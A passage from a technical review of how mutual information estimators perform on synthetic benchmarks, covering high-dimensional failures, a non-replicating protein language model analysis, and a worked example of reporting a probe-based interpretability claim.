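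Lee and Rhee found in 2024 that the best critic-based estimator depended on the type of data. For a true MI of 10 bits, SMILE without clipping had the smallest mean squared error on Gaussians (1.3), NWJ on images (1.6), and SMILE with τ = 1 on text embeddings (0.3). InfoNCE had mean squared errors of 17 to 18 on all three. With batches of 64, its estimates cannot exceed 6 bits, so its squared error at 10 bits is at least 16.

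Images and text were in some ways easier than Gaussians. The estimates stayed reliable up to about four independent sources of shared information for Gaussians, 36 for images and 64 for text. This may be partly because every same-digit pair has the same pointwise score, ln 10, whereas the scores of Gaussian pairs vary, and vary more with more correlated coordinates. However, on the same suite, Ryu and colleagues found that a version of their estimator that used only one candidate did about as well as the full version on Gaussians but worse on images and text.

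Enlarging the images from 100 to 10,000 pixels hardly changed the estimates for a true MI of 1 bit. But enlarging an image only repeats its existing content, whereas the extra coordinates that made KSG fail were independent noise. In another test, Lee and Rhee put photographs behind the digits. The estimates dropped as the background became stronger. They attribute the drop to the estimators because, they argue, the true MI stays the same. However, a strong background can make some digits unreadable, which lowers the true MI too.

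They also ran estimators on the layers of a ResNet-50 image classifier they had trained on digits. The estimates were lower for the early layers than for the late ones. The data processing inequality rules this out for the true values, so the early-layer estimates must have been too low.

Hashmani and colleagues' 2025 test used ten datasets of 10,000 car and frog pairs, with an MI between 0.03 and 1.39 nats. The estimates of eight critic-based methods correlated with the true values at 0.99 or higher. Correlation is a lenient criterion, since an estimator that always returned half the true MI would have a correlation of 1. Typical errors ranged from 0.09 nats for NWJ to 0.30 nats for a version that trains the critic as a classifier.

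### The July 2026 suite

Foresti and colleagues compared seven estimators from three classes. KSG and WKL are nearest-neighbour methods. WKL, a weighted version of the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator, calculates entropies from neighbour distances and combines them into an MI estimate. MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE use critics. The last two are versions of the diffusion method MINDE. The conditional version models X given Y, and the joint version models X and Y together.

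In one series, each coordinate pair contributed 2 nats, and every estimator had 100,000 training pairs. The table gives estimates in nats, averaged over ten runs.

| Estimator | Gaussian, 2 dimensions (true MI 4) | Gaussian, 4 dimensions (8) | Gaussian, 64 dimensions (128) | Uniform, 64 dimensions (128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 4.00 | 7.38 | 4.95 | 4.50 |
| WKL | 4.02 | 8.23 | 60.7 | 10.1 |
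| MINE | 3.87 | 6.66 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| NWJ | 3.79 | 5.71 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| InfoNCE | 3.58 | 5.95 | 6.24 | 6.24 |
| MINDE, conditional | 3.92 | 7.81 | 99.6 | 50.1 |
| MINDE, joint | 3.93 | 7.82 | 103.1 | 30.9 |

Nearest-neighbour methods were almost exact in two dimensions. In 64 dimensions, critic-based methods levelled off below 10 nats, and only the diffusion methods came near 128 nats. InfoNCE stopped at 6.24 nats, its ceiling of ln 512 for a batch of 512.

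The uniform data in the last column have the same pointwise scores as the Gaussian data, so the drop in MINDE's estimates comes from the sharp edges discussed earlier. Some errors were overestimates. On another 64-dimensional distribution, where the true mutual information was 128 nats, joint MINDE returned 288. WKL's estimates varied widely between runs in high dimensions. On 32-dimensional Gaussians with a true value of 64 nats, they averaged 57 with a standard deviation of about 35.

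Sample size changed the ranking again. For four-dimensional Gaussians with 8 nats of mutual information, conditional MINDE estimated 360 nats from 100 pairs, 29 from 1,000 and 8.1 from 10,000. The critic-based estimators were less sensitive, and InfoNCE's estimate rose only from 5.1 to 5.95 nats as the number of pairs grew from 100 to 100,000.

Foresti and colleagues conclude that nearest-neighbour methods lead in low dimensions, especially when MI is high, but their detailed results are more mixed. In tests with one to three dimensions and 10,000 pairs, the critic-based methods MINE and InfoNCE had an average error of 0.30 nats on Gaussians with 5 nats, against 0.64 for WKL and 0.83 for KSG. At 10 nats, diffusion was best. On a skewed distribution called log-gamma-exponential, WKL was off by only 1.1 nats at 10 nats, and the critic-based methods by about 4 to 5. The paper's summary charts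 use the best estimate within each class of methods for each task, which requires knowing the true MI.

The team made even low-dimensional tasks hard by training flows to bend correlated Gaussians into circles, interleaved half-moons and an S-shaped ribbon. For a true MI of 5 nats, InfoNCE's average error was 1.0 nats on the circles, 2.1 on the half-moons and 3.2 on the ribbon, compared with 0.3 on plain Gaussians.

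The image tests used handwritten digits from MNIST and small photographs from CIFAR-10. For the photographs, a trained ResNet first reduced each image to an embedding of 16 or 512 numbers. The table gives the errors in nats.

| Estimator | Raw digits, same class (true MI 2.3) | Raw digits, brightness (5) | 16-number embeddings, same class (2.3) | 512-number embeddings, same class (2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
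| KSG | too slow | too slow | 0.00 | too slow |
| WKL | too slow | too slow | 2.30 | too slow |
| MINE | 0.40 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| NWJ | 1.36 | 3.49 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | too slow | too slow | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MINDE, conditional | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.12 | unstable |
| MINDE, joint | unstable | unstable | 6.50 | unstable |

On raw digits, the errors for same-class pairs ranged from 0.40 to 1.36 nats. On the 16-number embeddings, KSG and all three critics were within 0.03 nats of the true MI at every level tested. The embedding had evidently separated the classes already, so estimating the MI required little more than matching ten clusters. WKL's error on these embeddings always equalled the true MI, as it would if the method returned zero every time.

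Critics failed completely on uncompressed CIFAR-10 images. The good results for car and frog pictures are consistent with this failure, because those pictures shared a single uniformly distributed number instead of a class that a critic must learn to recognise. The choice of network may matter too. Abdelaleem and colleagues report that their protocol, with a ResNet-20 backbone, reliably detected MI in CIFAR-10 data from far fewer than 3,072 samples, 3,072 being the number of values in each image.

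Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing data before estimating mutual information, even with neural methods. In their test, they knew that the variables shared only the class, and the embedding preserved it. With unknown data, compression may discard shared information, and then even a perfect estimate for the compressed data would be lower than the mutual information between the original variables.

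### Why estimates level off

Every estimator in the low-dimensional tests underestimated MI when it was high, even on Gaussian data. Foresti and colleagues propose three causes besides having too few samples.

Numerical instability is the one that arises even for a plain Gaussian pair. A small error Δρ in the correlation changes the MI by about

Δρ · ρ/(1 − ρ²),

which is close to e^(2I)Δρ when the MI is high. An error of one millionth shifts the result by 0.00005 nats when the MI is 2 nats, but by 0.16 when it is 6. Single-precision arithmetic, which most neural networks use, has rounding errors not far below this size.

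The error comes from rounding rather than a lack of data, so collecting more data would not remove it. The sampling error of a correlation is about (1 − ρ²)/√N, so it shrinks as ρ approaches 1. Multiplying it by the factor above gives an MI error of only about ρ/√N, or at most 0.01 nats for 10,000 pairs, however high the MI is. An investigator who knows that the data are Gaussian can therefore measure up to about 17 nats by using double precision.

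Rounding also can't explain the results in four dimensions, where each coordinate pair had only 2 nats and NWJ's estimate still stopped at 5.7 nats when the true value was 8. InfoNCE's ceiling of 6.24 nats is close to the 6.56 nats at which rounding should take effect, so the cause can't be identified from the level at which estimates stop rising.

Their next obstacle is variation in the pointwise scores. In their example, X and Y both fall in one fixed range with probability p and are independent within it. Otherwise, they both fall in the same one of n narrow cells. The score is −ln p in the first case and ln n − ln(1 − p) in the second. If p is ½ and the MI is 10 nats, half the pairs have a score of 0.7 and half have a score of 19.3, so the standard deviation is 9.3. For a single Gaussian pair, the standard deviation would be below 1.

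With a perfect critic, averaging the scores of 10,000 pairs would give an error of only about 0.1 nats. In the suite's version of this task, the average errors at 10 nats were between 3.6 and 6.9 nats, so the scatter of the scores is unlikely to be the main source of error. Foresti and colleagues suggest that estimators fail to learn the highly variable part of the distribution, which turns the variance into bias.

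Slight noise, by contrast, destroys information instead of hiding it. Diffusion methods add such noise themselves, but measurement noise has the same effect. For a Gaussian pair with 10.0 nats of MI, adding independent noise to both variables, with a standard deviation one thousandth of theirs, lowers the true MI to 6.6 nats. No estimator can recover the difference from the noisy data. The initial rate of loss is half the average squared gradient of the pointwise MI, so information is lost fastest where a tiny change in X or Y changes the pointwise MI sharply. When 64 coordinate pairs have 2 nats each, the same noise removes only about 0.003 of the 128 nats.

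### Is every assumption-free estimate at most log N?

Foresti and colleagues remark that any estimator without assumptions returns at most ln N. This does hold for the plug-in estimator, because N pairs contain at most N different values. KSG has a similar ceiling, which for k = 1 is about ln N + 0.58, or 12.1 nats for 100,000 pairs, because the counts in its formula can't be below zero.

The suite's own results show that the remark doesn't hold for every procedure. Given 100 sample pairs of four-dimensional Gaussian variables with 8 nats of mutual information, WKL's estimates averaged 8.35 nats over ten runs, with a standard deviation of about 2, although ln 100 is only 4.6.

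WKL's assumption of a smooth density affects whether its estimate is right but not how high the estimate can go, because WKL runs the same calculation whether or not the density is smooth. It was accurate on four-dimensional Gaussians because their density is smooth and their dimension is low. On 64-dimensional uniform data, it returned 10 of the 128 nats.

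## Whether a passed benchmark vouches for a measurement on a real model

Testing an estimator on data whose MI is known can show that it is unreliable under the tested conditions or accurate on the tested distributions. A real model's activations follow some other distribution, whose MI nobody can calculate. Trusting the estimate there therefore requires an argument that the real data resemble the benchmark data in whatever causes the estimator's errors. Such arguments can fail, and *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi, 2026) describes an estimator that passed every synthetic test and then gave results on real data whose sign depended on the random seed.

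### Two distributions behind the same activations

Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 sentences through a model and estimates that a layer has 60 nats of MI with its input. Now suppose the sentences are instead drawn at random from a fixed list of 100 million sentences with their activations. The MI is then at most ln 100,000,000, or 18.4 nats. By the resampling argument behind the logarithmic limit, more than half of the 10,000-sentence samples from this list look exactly like samples from the original source. The estimator therefore returns about 60 nats for those too, which is more than 40 nats too high. If it returned 18 nats instead, it would be right about the list but wrong about the original source if the MI there really is 60. A good score on other distributions doesn't change this.

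A researcher who picks sentences at random from a corpus of 100 million is sampling from such a list. The MI between the layer and a sentence from the corpus is at most 18.4 nats, but it may be several times higher for English sentences in general. The activations look the same in both cases, so the researcher can tell which value is correct only by knowing where the sentences came from.

This problem affects only estimates above about twice the logarithm of the sample size. A smaller estimate can still be too low, because the sample may hide a dependence, as with the secret bit that only a key holder can read.

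Defenders of calibration can answer that nobody designs a language model to make a critic fail. Every instrument relies on assumptions that its readings cannot prove. A chemist who calibrates a balance with known weights assumes that it will weigh the next sample just as accurately, and nobody asks for proof that it will do so for every possible object. Abdelaleem and colleagues accept that no estimator works without some assumption of smoothness. Their estimator also needs the dependence to lie in only a few hidden variables, and it needs a critic flexible enough and a sample large enough to capture those variables.

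The reply is correct that science rarely offers distribution-free guarantees, and requiring them would rule out most useful measurements. But the chemist knows that a balance responds to weight and hardly at all to colour. Nobody has a comparable list of what critics respond to, so we need experiments to find out which features of the real data a benchmark must match.

### An apparent loss that did not replicate

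Protein language models learn from amino-acid sequences much as language models learn from text. Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and colleagues (*ORBIT-FMIB*, 2026) asked whether one of them, ESM-2, keeps information about how mutations interact. They used published measurements of GB1, a small protein domain, covering 149,361 of the 160,000 possible variants at four positions. A second-order interaction is the part of two mutations' joint effect that their separate effects don't explain. Third- and fourth-order interactions extend this to three and four mutations.

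The measurement took several steps:

1. Choose one alternative amino acid at each of the four positions. With and without each mutation, this gives a "cube" of 16 variants.
2. Split the 16 fitness values into components by adding and subtracting them in fixed patterns. Four components are first-order, six second-order, four third-order and one fourth-order.
3. Apply the same patterns to ESM-2's activations, which gives a vector of 2,560 numbers for each component.
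4. Train a MINE critic to estimate the MI between vector and fitness component across 8,210 cubes, separately for each component and each of 31 stages of the model.
5. Divide the estimate at the last stage by the highest estimate at any stage. The result is the component's retention.

Retention averaged 0.966 for first- and second-order interactions and 0.859 for third- and fourth-order ones. The 0.107 difference suggested that the model loses information about complex interactions as it processes a sequence.

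The team had tested the method on synthetic data, where it correctly identified which orders were present and where information disappeared. At 2,560 dimensions the critic substantially underestimated moderate and strong MI, so the team stopped relying on absolute values and checked whether the critic could rank known retention patterns, which it did. Another test could not fail because it compared only four labels, so its p-value could never fall below 1/3. A corrected version, with 20 repetitions per scenario, found no false differences.

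The team then trained all 1,395 critics again with the same code, data and seeds, and the difference shrank to −0.017. When they changed only how they formed the shuffled pairs, they got differences of −0.011 and +0.015. The same kind of comparison had passed the synthetic tests. Leaving out one amino acid as a robustness check had increased the original difference to −0.184, but the team had run that check only once.

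### What the audit found

In the follow-up audit, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues traced much of the instability to the retention measure, which divides by the highest of 31 noisy estimates. Noise often inflates that estimate. A direct comparison of the average estimates for lower and higher orders varied far less across seeds. Its standard deviation was 0.06 to 0.34 times its mean, compared with 0.54 to 14.2 times for the retention contrast, although the 14.2 partly reflects a mean close to zero.

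Estimates from individual critics still varied between runs. Matching critics from the two runs differed by 0.08 to 0.09 nats on average, about as much as critics trained with different seeds. In one case, the same code and seed gave −0.06 nats on one machine and 0.62 on another with a different graphics processor. The estimates also depended on how the pairs were shuffled. The original method matched each vector with the fitness value a fixed number of rows further down a sorted table, where nearby cubes may resemble each other. Its estimates were only 70% to 74% as large as those from better-mixed pairs.

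The audit also replaced MINE with InfoNCE, SMILE, and a variant of MINE that clips the scores of both true and shuffled pairs. All three passed every test in the synthetic suite. On the real data, the lower-order average exceeded the higher-order average by 0.13 to 0.29 nats for MINE, SMILE and the clipped variant with every seed. For InfoNCE, the difference was −0.116, 0.041 and 0.091 nats with the three seeds.

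The audit attributes InfoNCE's failure to the weaker and noisier signal in the real data. The size of the synthetic contrast supports this explanation. InfoNCE measured that contrast as −0.94, nearly nine times the −0.107 in the original finding. An error of 0.1 would barely change a contrast that large, but it could reverse the sign of one near 0.1.

### Stable estimates that miss most of the information

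The audit next tested critics at the sizes of two other protein models, ProtT5 with 4,096 dimensions and ESM-1v with 5,120. It used no activations from either model, only a synthetic channel of the same size:

R = gEu + η.

E is a standard Gaussian variable, u is a fixed unit vector, and η adds independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 to every coordinate. The MI between R and E is ½ ln(1 + g²), which is 0.35 nats for g = 1 and 0.59 nats for g = 1.5. There were 7,352 training samples, as with the protein data. The table gives the share of the true MI that each critic recovered, averaged over three datasets.

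| Critic | 4,096 dimensions, 0.35 nats | 4,096 dimensions, 0.59 nats | 5,120 dimensions, 0.35 nats | 5,120 dimensions, 0.59 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 12% | 24% | 11% | 20% |
| MINE, both terms clipped | 10% | 29% | 14% | 22% |
| SMILE | 11% | 26% | 13% | 20% |
| Control critic, given u | 94% | 98.7% | 108% | 93.3% |

An estimator passed at a given size if its estimates exceeded its own estimates for unrelated data by 0.05 nats in all six comparisons. The first three critics failed at both sizes because many of their estimates for the weaker signal fell short. The requirement was lenient, since finding a seventh of the weaker signal would have been enough.

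Yet the failing critics ranked the two signals correctly, and their estimates varied little between seeds. This stability doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since an estimator that always returned zero would be perfectly stable too. Different seeds share the same data, network design and training procedure, so a flaw in any of these affects them all in the same way. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* points out that agreement between different methods cannot rule out a shared bias either.

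The logarithmic limit does not explain the failure, because it allows guarantees of up to 22.8 nats for 7,352 samples. The control critic shows that the signal was recoverable with help, but it received only the projection of R onto u. This both supplied the direction and reduced the input from thousands of dimensions to one, and the audit cannot separate the effects of these two advantages.

A simple calculation suggests that the data were sufficient without this help. Averaging the product of R and E over the training sample gives a vector made up of a signal along u, with squared length g², and noise with a squared length of about 5,120/7,352, or 0.70. Projecting new data onto this vector would keep about 0.50 of the 0.59 nats, or 0.23 of the 0.35. At least part of the failure must therefore lie in how the critics learn. However, the calculation assumes a linear relationship, which the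 critics had to learn from the data.

The channel has a single hidden variable, so it seems to meet the condition that Abdelaleem and colleagues set for reliable estimates. But every coordinate in the channel has its own noise, unlike in their 500-dimensional test, where ten variables generated all the coordinates of X. The audit did not test their protocol.

### What ridge regression added

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. It has an exact solution, so repeating it on the same data gives the same answer. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues used it to predict the fitness components from ESM-2's activations. Averaged over layers 1 to 30, it explained 98% of the variance in held-out first-order components, 96% for second-order, 91% for third-order and 82% for fourth-order. In a check with mismatched targets, it never explained more than 0.6%. With ESM-1v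 and ProtT5, the share explained also declined with order, to about 85% for fourth-order components.

This is good evidence that all four orders are present in a form that a linear predictor can use. It may also indicate how much MI the MINE critics missed. If a first-order component were Gaussian, explaining 98.3% of its variance would imply at least 2.0 nats of MI, but the critics averaged 1.0 nats at the last layer. This is only a hint, because the audit doesn't compare the two scales and fitness data may be far from Gaussian.

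The regression compares orders rather than layers, so it does not show that higher-order information disappears with depth. Higher-order components may also be noisier, which would make them harder to predict from any representation. Fifteen of the 16 variants in a held-out cube can also occur in other cubes, so the result may not extend to unfamiliar mutations.

The original question of whether ESM-2 loses higher-order information therefore remains open. It is also unclear why the critics failed at the larger sizes. Testing a range of dimensions might have separated the possible causes, but the team did not do this.

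The audit recommends six steps for claims of this kind:

1. Estimate the MI of mismatched data to find the level below which a result means nothing.
2. Compare critics trained on pooled data with critics trained on each subset, to expose shortcuts.
3. Measure variation across seeds, complete runs and ways of forming shuffled pairs.
4. Repeat the measurement with at least three independent combinations of seed and run.
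5. Evaluate the same trained critic with at least two kinds of shuffled pairs.
6. Report a direction only if it survives all these checks.

An estimator could pass all six numbered steps and still miss four-fifths of the information. The steps don't include a test of whether the estimator can recover a known signal, like the one with the control critic, although the audit's conclusion calls for such a test.

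### Matching the size and strength of the data

Calibration should match the real data at least in the number of dimensions and of independent samples. Nothnagel and Geiger did this for their small binary layers and found where the estimate stops rising. Matching the signal's strength is harder, since that is what the researcher wants to find out. One solution is to test a range of known values and use the resulting curve to interpret the real estimate. At 5,120 dimensions, MINE returned 0.04 nats for a true 0.35 and 0.12 nats for a true 0.59. An estimate of 0.12 nats on real activations would then suggest a true value near 0.59. But this curve holds for a linear signal in Gaussian noise, and another kind of dependence could give a different curve.

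### Planting a known signal in real activations

A researcher can keep the real activations and make only the dependence artificial. For each activation vector t, draw a label that is 1 with probability

p(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−w·t)),

where w is a chosen direction. Writing h(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p, the MI between label and activations is

h(average of p(t)) − average of h(p(t)).

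If the two labels are about equally common, 10,000 vectors determine this value to within about 0.02 bits at 99% confidence. A longer w gives a higher MI, up to the label's entropy of 1 bit. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for finding informative features in DNA and RNA sequences, simulates labels this way from five real feature columns. It treats an empty result as informative only if the same procedure can find a planted effect of comparable size.

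Larger amounts of MI require a longer secret. If a random string of k bits determines a change to the activations, a decoder that recovers the string shows that the MI is close to k bits, as with the 64-bit secret. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports that a single trained input vector made the language model Llama-3.1-8B reproduce nearly 800 random tokens. Even at 5 bits per token, that is about 4,000 bits, far more than most MI benchmarks contain. But each text needs its own optimised vector, which need not resemble anything the model produces in normal use.

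Planted signals also show what a negative result could have missed. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) injected a known signal at increasing strengths into descriptions of real training checkpoints. The test reliably separated the injected signal from a control only when it was about 7.7 times as strong as the signal already present. The paper makes no claim about weaker signals, and its calibration covers only linearly aligned signals like the one injected. Similarly, testing an estimator on a simulated label that depends on a single direction does not show whether it would detect a label that depends on whether two features match.

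### Shuffled pairs and consistency tests

Complete shuffling makes the true MI zero, so any nonzero estimate is an error. A partial shuffle can reveal errors that a complete shuffle hides. An early version of the protein study trained one critic on all interactions of the same order. When the team mismatched the cubes but kept the mutated positions matched, the estimate stayed high because the critic had learned to recognise the positions. With six pairs of positions, this alone can account for up to ln 6, or 1.8 nats, which is more than any of the audit's average estimates at the last layer. A complete shuffle would have missed the problem because it would have mismatched the positions too. Training a separate critic for each set of positions brought the estimate under the partial shuffle close to zero.

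These controls test only whether an estimator finds too much, so a critic that detects nothing also passes. Besides the additivity test described earlier, Song and Ermon proposed two more that need no known MI. One requires independent variables to give zero. The other, the data processing test, compares two estimates:

1. The MI between an image and its top rows.
2. The MI between two copies of the image and those rows plus a smaller part of the same rows.

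The repeated material adds no information, so the estimates should agree, but MINE's estimates on handwritten digits did not. An estimator based on generative models did almost perfectly on the additivity test but failed the independence test. No estimator passed all three tests on images.

Song and Ermon call these conditions necessary but not sufficient. An estimator that always returned a fifth of the true MI would satisfy them all. They argue that such a constant factor would be harmless for some uses, but the audit's critics recovered a larger share of the stronger signal than of the weaker one, so their error was not a constant factor. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* objects that tests without the true MI can mislead. That is a good reason to distrust a pass, but a clear failure is still evidence against the estimator,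 because the true MI always has these properties.

The data processing inequality provides another check within a network, but it applies only between complete layers, not selected parts of them. In ESM-2, the second-order part of the activations explains none of the variance at layer 0 and about 96% of it later. This doesn't violate the inequality, because each position's vector at layer 0 depends only on the amino acid there, and later layers compute the interactions from the full set of vectors.

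### Networks whose variables are known by design

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to build networks with known internal workings. Researchers can compile a simple program directly into the weights, or train a conventional network to follow a prescribed explanation. InterpBench combines the two by training transformers to carry out the same computation as compiled ones, but with more natural weights. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses these networks to test whether AI agents can explain what each component does. Researchers could also use them to test MI estimators, because the program and the choice of inputs determine the entropy of every variable.

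Building such networks often fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) started with 30 further programs but ended up with only eight usable networks, because 21 of the trained transformers did not reproduce their program's behaviour and one program took too long to compile.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) trains transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and influences each token. Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of each state after any sequence. The MI between the current state and the tokens so far is therefore the state's entropy minus the average entropy of these probabilities. A layer computed from only those tokens cannot contain more information about the state, so a higher estimate must be an error.

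Testing on data whose true variables are known can expose failures that the usual scores hide. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders meant to break activations down into meaningful features. On synthetic activations, three types explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 true features. Some measures can't be tested this way. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) had to leave two out of its synthetic comparison because one needs natural text and the other needs a real language model.

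### A worked report for one claim

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that layer 20 of a language model encodes whether a customer's email is a complaint. The layer has 4,096 dimensions. With invented numbers, the report could look like this:

| Item | What the researcher reports |
|---|---|
| Claim | Layer 20 contains at least a stated amount of information about the label |
| Variables | A human judgement, complaint or not, and the layer's vector at the last token |
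| Population | Emails to one company in 2026, at most one per customer |
| Sample | A coin toss picks each label, then the researcher draws an email with that label: 10,000 for training and 10,000 for testing |
| Label entropy | Exactly 1 bit, because of the coin toss |
| Estimate | A linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.20 bits on the test emails, so the estimate is 0.80 bits |
| Guarantee | At least 0.68 bits with 99% confidence |
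| Repeated training | 0.79 to 0.81 bits across three seeds and two training samples |
| Shuffled labels | No information found |
| Planted labels | The probe finds 0, 0.10 and 0.70 bits when the true MI is 0.05, 0.20 and 0.80 |
| Baseline | A linear probe on the email's word counts finds 0.65 bits |

With the same 1% uniform guess as in the part-of-speech example, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.12 bits for 10,000 independent test emails. This guarantee depends on how the researcher drew the sample and holds even if the probe has never passed a benchmark.

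The planted labels would matter more if the probe had found nothing, because the model could still encode 0.05 bits of information, or more in a form that a linear probe can't read. The probe did find information, but the baseline shows that the words alone reveal most of the label, so this result is weak evidence that the model has learned anything about complaints.

The researcher could then write: "With 99% confidence, layer 20 contains at least 0.68 bits about whether an email from this population is a complaint. A linear probe can read this information, but we did not test whether the model uses it."

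If the same probe found only 0.30 bits at layer 30, the researcher could report that the label had become harder to read with a linear probe. To claim that the model had lost the information, they would need an upper bound on the MI at layer 30, which neither the probe nor a passed benchmark can provide.
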